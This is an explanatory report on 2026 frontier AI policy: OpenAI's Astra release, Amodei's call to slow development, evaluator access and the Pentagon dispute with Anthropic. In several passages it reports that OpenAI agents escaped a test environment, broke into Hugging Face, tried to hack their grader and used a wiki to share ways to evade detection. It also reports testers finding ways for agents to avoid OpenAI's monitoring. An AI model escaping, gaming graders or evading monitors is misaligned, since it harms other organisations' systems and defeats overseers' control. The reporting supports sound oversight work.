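On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was slowing the release of Astra, its next major model. Under OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, a model's hacking ability is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or carry out a new kind of attack when given only a general goal. OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. It expanded its testing, paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules, and began monitoring every use in which the model could act as an agent.

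Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no frontier laboratory had previously committed to slowing one of its models because of the model's hacking ability. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if a model's abilities grew beyond the company's control, but it dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that the world could become less safe if careful developers paused while others continued.

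OpenAI also paused part of its training for two weeks, partly because its models had broken into Hugging Face. It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer, as *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes, and restarted it on 28 August.

Altman presented the delay as an exception. According to Webull, he wrote on X that it was not a good strategy to "keep powerful models to a chosen few", but that OpenAI needed a little longer to safely make Astra generally available.

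He kept his word about the general model. On 1 September OpenAI rated Astra Critical, the first of its models to reach that level. Willison reported in *GPT‑6 Astra* (2026) that the release began two days later with a limited set of organisations, and that paying ChatGPT users were to follow within days. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to get round its safeguards, while its predecessor refused 59%.

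OpenAI kept Astra's advanced security functions for a small group of testers. It acknowledged that this would also prevent some legitimate defensive work, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). Blue users were supposed to get these functions next, but in late autumn OpenAI was still reserving them for approved Red organisations and said it was working on extending access. By then, an independent researcher could apply to use Anthropic's best Mythos model with reduced safeguards but could not normally get the same from OpenAI's best model, although OpenAI had been the more open company in April.

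### Comparing the terms

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Users at first | About 50 organisations in April, about 200 in June | Thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, under April's plan |
| Main criterion at first | How many people depend on the organisation's software | Verified identity and legitimate security work |
| What individuals need now | Paid plan, photo identity document, possibly a live selfie | Paid plan, identity check, physical security key, age 18 or over |
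| After a refusal | Can reapply after seven days | No appeal in the published overview |
| Price per million tokens read / written | Mythos Preview $25 / $125; Fable 5 and Mythos 5 $10 / $50 | Astra $10 / $50 |
| From announcement to public version | Nine weeks | Under four weeks |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. A security review in which the model read ten million tokens and wrote one million would have cost $375 with Mythos Preview, but $150 with Mythos 5 or Astra at the standard rate. The companies no longer differ much on price. Both also subsidise defenders with credits. Anthropic added $35 million for open-source security in August, and OpenAI's *Daybreak* page advertises $1 billion.

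The release times are harder to compare. Anthropic's nine weeks began when it announced a finished model that partners were already using, while OpenAI's four weeks began when it announced a delay to a model that nobody outside the company had. OpenAI also went second, so it could learn from three months of Anthropic's experience with Fable 5. Neither company has released the advanced security functions to the general public.

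Neither company offers an appeal to anyone outside it. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees a breach of its policies. OpenAI considers, among other things, an applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", which is hard to reconcile with the objective criteria it promised in April. Neither company's rules commit it to giving rejected applicants its reasons on request, though American banks must do so when they refuse someone a loan.

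### How much a head start helps

The case for restricted release is that it gives people time to fix flaws before attackers get the model. Suppose a model can find a flaw in hospital software in an hour, the software's developers need two weeks to repair it, and hospitals need another month to install the repair. If everyone gets the model on the same day, attackers have about six weeks to use the flaw. If the developers get it nine weeks early, hospitals can install the repair before attackers get the model.

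Glasswing's first partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6-Cyber had found over 400 in the core of one popular operating system.

Anthropic wrote in June, however, that the main difficulty was now checking, reporting and fixing the flaws the models found. If volunteers receive reports of 500 flaws and can repair ten a week, 410 will remain after nine weeks. A joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, concluded that defenders were "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term. In such cases a longer head start may help less than paying for more repair work, which both companies' credits do only indirectly.

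A head start also ends when someone else builds a similar model. Anthropic predicted on 2 June that many other companies would have such models within six to twelve months, and about two months later OpenAI announced that Astra might be one. The next developer may not restrict its model. This supports OpenAI's argument for admitting many defenders quickly, because an organisation still waiting for permission when the restrictions stop mattering will not have repaired anything.

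### Power over who is protected

Anthropic's selection protected many people who never had access, because everyone who installs an update benefits when the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw. Choosing the organisations behind the most widely used software was a sensible way to use 200 places, but it did much less for software with few users, such as a billing program written for one town's water company. Attackers often look for easy targets, so a small utility might even be in more danger once the big suppliers had repaired their products.

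Choosing who gets access also affects competition. Glasswing's launch partners included CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which sell security products. A smaller rival that Anthropic had not chosen would have had to compete without the model these companies were using. Axios saw a similar danger in both Anthropic's and OpenAI's programmes, and noted that selective access also let the two companies make money from capabilities they were restricting. OpenAI at least states that buying a contract does not guarantee access to Daybreak.

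Both companies now also let approved security firms build the restricted models into their products. OpenAI does this through a partner programme, and Anthropic announced similar arrangements in August. A hospital can benefit from the models without applying to an AI company for access, but it depends on a supplier that the AI company has approved and can presumably drop.

The US government can also restrict access. Fortune (2026) reported that when the Trump administration restricted foreign access to Fable 5 in June, Anthropic suspended both that model and Mythos 5 for about two weeks, until the government relaxed its controls. Even a European power company that Anthropic had chosen for Glasswing could therefore lose access because of a US government decision.

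Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might eventually be best placed to run large security projects like this one. Such a body could also decide who gets access, publish its criteria and hear appeals, which would address much of Altman's complaint about a single laboratory. But Anthropic and OpenAI each still decide who gets access to their own models.

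### A difference in numbers and timing

The two companies started from different principles in April, when Anthropic mainly asked how many people depended on an applicant and OpenAI mainly asked whether the applicant was genuine. A volunteer who maintained a little-used program could pass OpenAI's test but not Anthropic's. By October Anthropic had added identity checks and opened its programme to individuals, while OpenAI was reserving its best tools for organisations it had approved separately.

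The two companies were also dealing with different models in April. OpenAI's open policy applied to GPT-5.4, which it had rated below its Critical level. When OpenAI had a model it considered Critical, it too began with a small group of testers.

A company might do this without changing its principles. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are criminals. An identity check catches 90 of the criminals but wrongly rejects 5% of the honest applicants, so the company admits 9,405 honest applicants and 10 criminals. If the model helps a criminal only slightly, the identity check is clearly better than choosing 200 trusted organisations and turning everyone else away. If each criminal could use the model to break into dozens of hospitals, limiting access to the 200 organisations may be better, at least until the hospitals have fixed the flaws.

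OpenAI probably accepts more of this risk than Anthropic to widen access, and Altman has been more critical of restriction. But both companies say they want wide access eventually, and both released their strongest general models within weeks while holding back the most dangerous functions. Anthropic has not kept a model from the public once it had safeguards it trusted, and OpenAI has not released a model it rated Critical without safeguards. Either act would show a difference of principle.

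## The September 2026 call to slow down

On 12 September 2026, Amodei (2026) called on AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier* to improve their models more slowly. Altman endorsed the idea the same day, three weeks before he told Politico how far apart OpenAI and Anthropic were.

### What prompted the essay

Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because models were getting better at building their successors. A model that can write code and run experiments helps its developers finish the next one sooner, and that one helps them even more. Suppose a laboratory takes ten months to build a model, each new model cuts the time needed for the next by a fifth, and a proper safety check takes four months. At first, the laboratory could finish checking each model before the next was ready. But the sixth model would take only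 3.3 months, so it would be ready before the check on the fifth was finished.

The second reason was that in July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from a test environment broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face, and the attack was unrelated to their task. Amodei wrote that the agents acted like a "fanatically devoted collective", sacrificing themselves for the group's success, and that they tried to hack the program grading them.

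OpenAI's handling of such incidents made matters worse. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that researchers later found OpenAI had kept quiet about an earlier case, in which its agents took over a German programming wiki. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to share tips on avoiding restrictions and detection. At the end of September, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began breaking into outside systems.

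Anthropic has reported four less severe incidents of its own, in which Claude models reached the internet from test environments and got into other organisations' systems without permission. Amodei thought every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face break-in had happened to it.

He was also under pressure from his own staff. Earlier that week Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, a safety lead who stayed at Anthropic, agreed publicly and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Berkowitz thought the essay was not necessarily a direct response to the resignation but would have much the same effect as one.

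### The warning about the next 6 to 12 months

Nobody was hurt at Hugging Face, and the damage was small. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, or between March and September 2027, a group of agents that was just as badly misaligned but more capable could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers under common control). He thought this might cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

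He gave no probability, and the period he named has not yet begun. His warning depends on models becoming much more capable while their developers make little progress on misalignment. The best evidence on the first condition came in November from METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, after an 11-week study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this. It tentatively estimated that help from AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. On the simplest interpretation, Anthropic's pace without that help would have been about 1.2 times the old one.

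These figures are uncertain. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the tests, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. At 1.1 times, a year's progress would take almost 11 months, which is little reason for alarm, but at 2.9 times it would take about four. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers, and messier work may not be speeding up as much. Still, METR's central estimate supports Amodei's first reason fairly well, and METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

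It is much weaker evidence about misalignment. If companies learn to train agents that do not attack outside systems, more capable agents would not necessarily be more dangerous. Amodei argues that companies should slow down because they need time to learn this.

### A plan in three steps

Under the first step of Amodei's plan, every frontier company would let a team of outside evaluators work inside it with roughly an employee's access. The evaluators would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.

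The second step is for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to "unchecked" progress. The third is for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance. Nolan reports that these agreements would start with matters in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

The first step was the only one Anthropic promised to take on its own. The essay's most quoted line is "we must slow the pace", but it did not commit Anthropic to delay training its next model. Amodei wrote that pacing meant taking enough time to make models safe and let outsiders confirm their safety, not halting training.

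He also explained why he had not supported the 2023 calls for a pause. Models were too weak then to deceive anyone competently or to act on their own for long, so he thought studying their dangers would have been like studying bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study. He believed an extra year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if companies spent the time on alignment.

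The 60-to-90-day wait he proposed in November would provide much less than a year or two of extra time. The AI Futures Project expects it to delay the full automation of AI research by only about two months, so most of the extra time would have to come from other measures, such as the government's power to block training or an agreement among the companies.

### Altman's agreement and Sacks's reply

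Altman wrote that he agreed with Amodei "that we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give outside evaluators the same kind of access. Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right". Berkowitz notes that Anthropic is a major customer of Musk's data centres, so Musk had a business reason to be polite.

David Sacks replied that the companies were already free to slow down. Legally they were, and OpenAI had paused some of its training in August. But a company that slows down alone may lose customers to one that doesn't.

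In an example with invented numbers, two laboratories compete for a market worth $100 billion. They split it equally if they move at the same speed, but if only one hurries, the one that hurries gets $70 billion. A serious accident would cost each laboratory $200 billion. The probability of an accident is 4% if both hurry, 2.5% if one does and 1% if neither does. A laboratory that hurries alone can therefore expect $70 billion − (0.025 × $200 billion) = $65 billion.

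| | B slows down | B hurries |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | A: 48, B: 48 | A: 25, B: 65 |
| A hurries | A: 65, B: 25 | A: 42, B: 42 |

A and B each expect to make $17 billion more by hurrying, whatever the other does. So both hurry and expect $42 billion each, although both would do better if they slowed down together. The table leaves out the harm an accident would do to everyone else, so the public has even more reason than the laboratories to want them to slow down.

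The two laboratories could agree to wait, but each would be tempted to cheat, so Amodei starts with evaluators. An evaluator working inside A could confirm to B that A had waited three months before using a new model, without revealing how the model works. Amodei also says that some useful coordination is legally difficult and would need government support. In the United States, for example, competitors that agree to delay their products may break competition law.

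A company could still benefit from slowing down alone if customers and staff rewarded it. If a reputation for caution were worth more than $17 billion to A, it would slow down whatever B did. Amodei has long relied on a similar incentive in his idea of a race to the top. In his November essay, he wrote that when recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies usually become much more interested in the practice after a few such conversations.

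He also admitted that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. In his September essay, he asked governments to require other frontier companies to match Anthropic's promise, which suggests he no longer thought reputation was enough.

### The White House agreement

On 29 September, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named with the term Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI, alongside the heads of Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia.

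Each company agreed to monitor its models during training and use, including for dangers in hacking, biology and chemistry, and to make sure the models do not break into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that this monitoring worked, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. A committee of independent board members would receive their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

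The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. The accord states that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in webindia123, *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence*, 2026). Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start" (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026).

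None of these measures limits how fast a company may improve its models. Amodei wrote in November that the accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. That slightly overstates the accord, because a company could comply by hiring an auditor who visited once a year and saw only what the company chose to show. The accord is more useful as a record of what all six companies say they should do, since a future Congress could ask any of them why those steps should not be law.

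The third step of Amodei's plan has made even less progress. In early October, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down cooperation despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, China's leader. Amodei still praised the White House in November for steps towards a hotline for the two countries to report AI incidents. According to Fortune, Altman also thinks the United States and China should cooperate on safety rules while they compete.

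### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Anthropic began to carry out its promise within a week. On 18 September it announced a partnership with the consulting company Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would test models and their safeguards. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years. If Anthropic spreads its share evenly, it would spend about $200 million a year, less than a day's revenue at its October rate. The announcement said the companies were still working out many of the details.

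METR's team followed on 15 October. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, desks in its offices and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) adds that the company was also working with SecureBio, another evaluator, and was in early talks with Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents had broken into. Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, said expertise and repeatable tests mattered as well as access.

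Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR, as a non-profit, probably meets this condition more easily than Accenture, which earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. A report that frightened customers away from frontier models could hurt Accenture's sales. Anthropic acknowledged that there is still no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, so Dave Karpf's question about who would pay the evaluators remains open.

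The promise of independence has been only partly kept. In September, Nolan reported that evaluators could publish their findings without Anthropic's editorial control. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the study that found the doubled pace, says that Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information. Anthropic used this right to remove most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

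Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. This is a reasonable motive for a company that wants the industry to slow down, since publishing a better training method would help everyone go faster. But a company would also remove such information to protect its trade secrets. Readers cannot tell which reason mattered more because they cannot see what was removed.

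METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to say where Anthropic had made cuts. This was a safeguard, because METR could have told the public if it thought Anthropic was hiding a serious danger. But other experts cannot check METR's reasoning. METR said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another team might have reached a different result.

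METR used its freedom to disagree with Anthropic, which suggests it wasn't only trying to please the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought those models might already have crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set for itself on automated research.

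Both reports drew on work that began in August, before Amodei made his promise, and METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models during the study. The reports therefore show how the two organisations worked together before METR's employees moved in, and the embedded team may see more. The doubled pace does not show that Anthropic ignored its own call to slow down, because more than a month of the study came before the essay. Scripps News' headline, *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), nevertheless mentions the two together.

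In the November essay Amodei went further and set out principles for legislation. He wrote that Anthropic had already taken several actions as "first steps" towards following them voluntarily, and hoped to formalise these over time. Until it does, Anthropic can abandon them, as it did in February with its earlier promise to pause training. Amodei also wrote that a complete pause was neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

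### OpenAI's pauses and the dismissal of three researchers

OpenAI did more than Anthropic to slow its own work. It paused training in August, before Altman made his promise, so those pauses do not count towards keeping it, but they show that he was willing to accept some delay. OpenAI announced another pause at the end of September, after the promise.

Altman also said that OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions", Basu reported. A listed company that delays a model may see its share price fall the same day, so staying private should make it easier to pause. Some pressure would remain, because OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion at the time from private investors, who also want a return.

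There is less evidence that OpenAI has kept its promise about evaluators. On 22 October METR reported on a test of the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents. Two researchers, from METR and the safety organisation Redwood Research, had spent three weeks testing it with deep access. They found several ways for an agent to avoid monitoring. They also learned that when they began the test, OpenAI had not been monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and reward. OpenAI now monitors every such run for its most capable models.

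This was a serious test, and OpenAI acted on the results. But the report described the system as of 21 July, more than seven weeks before Altman's promise. Three weeks of testing is also much less than giving testers a permanent place inside the company.

On 9 October, four weeks after that promise, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called their conduct a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found they broke its rules on handling sensitive information. The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

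The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was Korbak's job. In a letter, the three also said they feared that OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged other employees from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without the investigation's findings. A company can reasonably punish someone for giving an evaluator, even a trusted one, secrets it had no permission to see. A company could also use a secrecy rule to get rid of people who are telling an evaluator unwelcome things. Both accounts could be partly true if OpenAI asked researchers to work with METR without making clear what they could share.

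The dismissals could make OpenAI's promise harder to keep, whoever is right about them. Evaluators learn a lot from talking to staff, and METR interviewed about 15 employees for its study of Anthropic. An engineer who has seen three colleagues lose their jobs, one of them apparently over contact with METR, may answer an evaluator's questions more cautiously. OpenAI could reduce this problem by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell evaluators and protecting anyone who follows them.

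### Altman's remark at the DealBook Summit

When an interviewer at the New York Times' DealBook Summit asked about Anthropic's safety practices on 18 November, Altman said he did not know whether they were adequate. "I think they also don't really know what we're doing," he said, according to Katz. He described the situation as a race "in the fog of war" and called for more caution.

This sounds less hostile in full than in a headline. Altman was saying that neither side knew what the other was doing, and he was right that this makes a race more dangerous. In the example of the two laboratories, A might be willing to slow down if it knew that B was doing the same. If A cannot see what B is doing, it has to assume that B is not slowing down.

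Two weeks earlier, METR had partly answered the question by publishing its view that the models Anthropic had in July posed a low risk of catastrophe. Altman could fairly object that Anthropic had removed much of the evidence and that four months is a long time in AI. But outside evaluators are probably his best source on whether Anthropic is safe, because Anthropic is unlikely to let OpenAI's engineers investigate. Anthropic's leaders could likewise argue that outside evaluators are their best source on OpenAI.

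### Why agreement on pace left so much disagreement

Two companies can follow the same timetable and still disagree about who should have access to their models. If OpenAI and Anthropic each waited three months before using a new model to build its successor, OpenAI could still sell its model to everyone while Anthropic offered its own to 200 chosen organisations.

Altman's remarks to Politico are consistent with his September post. A slower pace is mainly a precaution against loss of control, which he had refused to risk. It does little about the scams he was willing to accept, because criminals can keep using models that are already available.

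It also helped that in September neither man said how many months a company should wait or how much computing power it should do without. Amodei proposed a number eleven weeks later, but we can't assume that Altman's endorsement covers it.

OpenAI and Anthropic differ most on what should happen to a company that refuses to slow down. Amodei wants the government to be able to stop that company's training. OpenAI wants shared standards for slowing or stopping but has not said who would enforce them. In the example, each laboratory gains $17 billion by hurrying while the other waits, so an unenforced standard would probably not last long.

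## The Pentagon dispute over limits on military use

On 27 February 2026, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth wrote that Anthropic was trying to "seize veto power" over the military's operational decisions. Anthropic said it had only refused to provide its models for two uses. Seven months later, Altman raised a similar concern when he objected to one lab controlling AI.

### The two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence but had always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance while those limits applied, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement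 with the company worth up to $200 million.

That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept these two. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) gave a different kind of reason for keeping each one. He thought fully autonomous weapons might one day be critical to national defence, but that current models were too unreliable to choose and attack targets with no person involved.

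He objected to mass surveillance on principle. American agencies can legally buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could combine these into a detailed picture of anyone's life. An official could, for example, list everyone who had attended a protest and then visited a particular clinic.

Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell replied that the military wanted neither mass surveillance of Americans, which he said was illegal, nor autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement, DW reported. The two sides still could not agree, perhaps partly because they meant different things by "mass surveillance". If the term covers only illegal surveillance, it excludes buying location records legally, which was the practice Amodei was worried about. Anthropic also complained that the Pentagon's final offer contained "legalese" that would let it disregard the limits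 "at will", according to Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

The Pentagon and Anthropic also disagreed about who should set the limits. In January, Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. On 24 February, he told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers, who "would never hold any veto power" over it.

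### The supply-chain designation

Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products could let someone spy on or sabotage government systems. He also said he might use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the limits. Amodei called the threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

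Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement barred military suppliers from using Claude even for work unrelated to the military.

Losing the contract would barely have hurt Anthropic, because it was worth at most $100 million a year, or about half a percent of the company's $19 billion run-rate revenue at the time (Goldman, 2026, *The Anthropic–OpenAI feud and their Pentagon dispute expose a deeper problem*). But Anthropic estimated that the wider measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 alone. In early March the Pentagon formally designated the company a risk under two laws.

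### OpenAI's agreement

On 27 February, the day of the ban, OpenAI reached its own agreement to supply classified systems. Altman sided with Anthropic on the limits themselves. In a post reproduced by TechYes, he wrote that two of OpenAI's most important principles were human responsibility for the use of force and a ban on domestic mass surveillance, and that the Pentagon agreed with both. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) adds a third limit, on high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. OpenAI said it had told the government that it opposed Anthropic's designation, and had asked the government to offer every lab the same terms and try to settle with Anthropic.

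In a leaked memo to his staff, Amodei called OpenAI's messaging "safety theater" and many of Altman's comments "straight up lies", Goldman reported.

The contract language OpenAI published gave him some grounds for suspicion. It allowed "all lawful purposes", essentially what Anthropic had refused to accept. It barred the AI from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control, and it prohibited only "unconstrained" monitoring of Americans' private information.

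OpenAI renegotiated within days and on 2 March announced an amendment that prohibits deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with purchased personal data. This closed the loophole that Amodei had described four days earlier. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement to use OpenAI's services.

The amendment covers only intentional surveillance, but Anthropic had also warned the Pentagon that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. For example, if an analyst asked an AI agent to map a foreign arms dealer's contacts, the agent might compile files on 300 Americans who had stayed at the same hotel. The amendment might not apply because nobody meant to monitor them.

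In early March, Altman answered questions on X about the deal. Semafor's *Sam Altman pledges OpenAI deference to government amid Anthropic rift* (2026) reports that he was "terrified" of AI companies behaving as though they were more powerful than the government. He also said that the government's dispute with Anthropic set "an extremely scary precedent". These views are compatible, because someone can want elected officials to have more power than companies and still object when those officials punish a company for turning down a contract.

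The first view is harder to reconcile with another of Altman's answers. He pledged that OpenAI would not conduct mass surveillance even if it became legal, because "it violates the Constitution". But American courts normally decide what the Constitution allows, so a company that refuses a legal use because of its own reading of the Constitution is doing much the same thing as Anthropic.

### Who enforces the limits

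The table compares the clauses that OpenAI published with the California court's description of Anthropic's terms.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of weapons where law or policy requires human control |
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data |
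| Where the model runs | Systems that the Pentagon and its contractors use | Cloud only, with safeguards that OpenAI runs |
| How the company can enforce its limits | Through the contract; it cannot see what users ask | Through the contract, automatic filters and security-cleared staff |

Anthropic's limit on weapons is stricter, but OpenAI has better means of enforcing its limits. An analyst who asked Claude to profile thousands of protesters from purchased phone records would breach Anthropic's terms, but Anthropic would find out only if somebody told it. Claude might refuse because of its training. OpenAI's filters might block the same request, and its staff might notice it.

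OpenAI relies heavily on running its models only in the cloud to keep them out of fully autonomous weapons, which it argues would need the model on board. This is convincing for a drone that has to work without a radio link, but less so for an air-defence battery with a reliable connection. In that case the contract would matter more, and its limit depends on what the rules require. OpenAI says the contract holds the Pentagon to the current rules even if they change. The published text cites one directive by its date, but the clause on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date, so the Pentagon's lawyers could argue that a later, looser policy applies.

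The Pentagon justified Anthropic's designation partly by warning that the company might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The California court found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has deployed it. OpenAI keeps "full discretion" over its safeguards and can update its filters. The Pentagon therefore gave OpenAI more practical control than Anthropic had.

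### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic filed two lawsuits on 9 March, because challenges under one of the two laws must go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington. In the other case, Judge Rita Lin in California suspended the government's measures in March and on 27 August ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims.

Lin found that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it in public and had given the company no chance to respond first. The law in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. An email from Emil Michael, the Pentagon official whose memo justified the designation, weakened the government's case. He wrote to Amodei the day after the designation took effect to say they were "very close" to a deal. Lin's order left the Pentagon free to choose another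 supplier.

On 25 September the appeals court upheld the other designation, two to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that this designation rests on a broader 2018 law, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic's motives were irrelevant. The company shapes what Claude will do each time it trains a new version, and the court reasoned that the Pentagon could not keep using old versions indefinitely.

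The appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law, but the courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin thought the government was mainly retaliating for public criticism, while the appeals court's majority thought it was responding to Anthropic's refusal of a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Lin's explanation fits the wider measures better, because a dispute over contract terms hardly explains a ban on selling Claude to a boot-maker. The majority's explanation is more plausible for the designation it reviewed, which excludes Claude only from the Pentagon's supply chain.

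Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law was aimed at deception and sabotage, not at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same designation. OpenAI could face this problem because its filters can deny the Pentagon a function and, on the majority's reading, good intentions are no defence.

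On 13 October Anthropic asked for a rehearing, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case. The full court had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

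The two rulings leave Anthropic roughly where it was in April, when MeriTalk described the effect of two similarly split decisions. Defence contractors may not use Claude for Pentagon work but may use it for other work, and other federal agencies may still buy it.

### Whether Anthropic claimed a veto

Altman's October remark was about one lab having the most powerful AI and deciding who benefits from it. Someone who shares his concern could cite this dispute as an example of a private company overruling an elected government. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in the appeals court, raised this objection in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepted that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argued that it should not become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful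 operations".

The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a December 2025 meeting. He said Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon that it would have to call them in real time for permission to make an exception to one of the limits. A phone call to San Francisco would be absurd if missiles were approaching a ship and only an autonomous system could respond fast enough. Lin interpreted the proposed arrangement as an offer to relax the limits and found no evidence that Anthropic had wanted any wider role in military decisions. Still, an officer who needed the company's permission to defend a ship could reasonably call that a veto.

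Michael's other example is much weaker. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a military operation, reportedly the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Michael did not identify anything Anthropic did to stop this use, and Amodei told the Pentagon that he had no objection to it. Anthropic's limits clearly left the armed forces a lot of freedom. During the dispute, the American military was also using a system that included Claude to identify and prioritise targets in Iran, according to a Washington Post report that Goldman cites.

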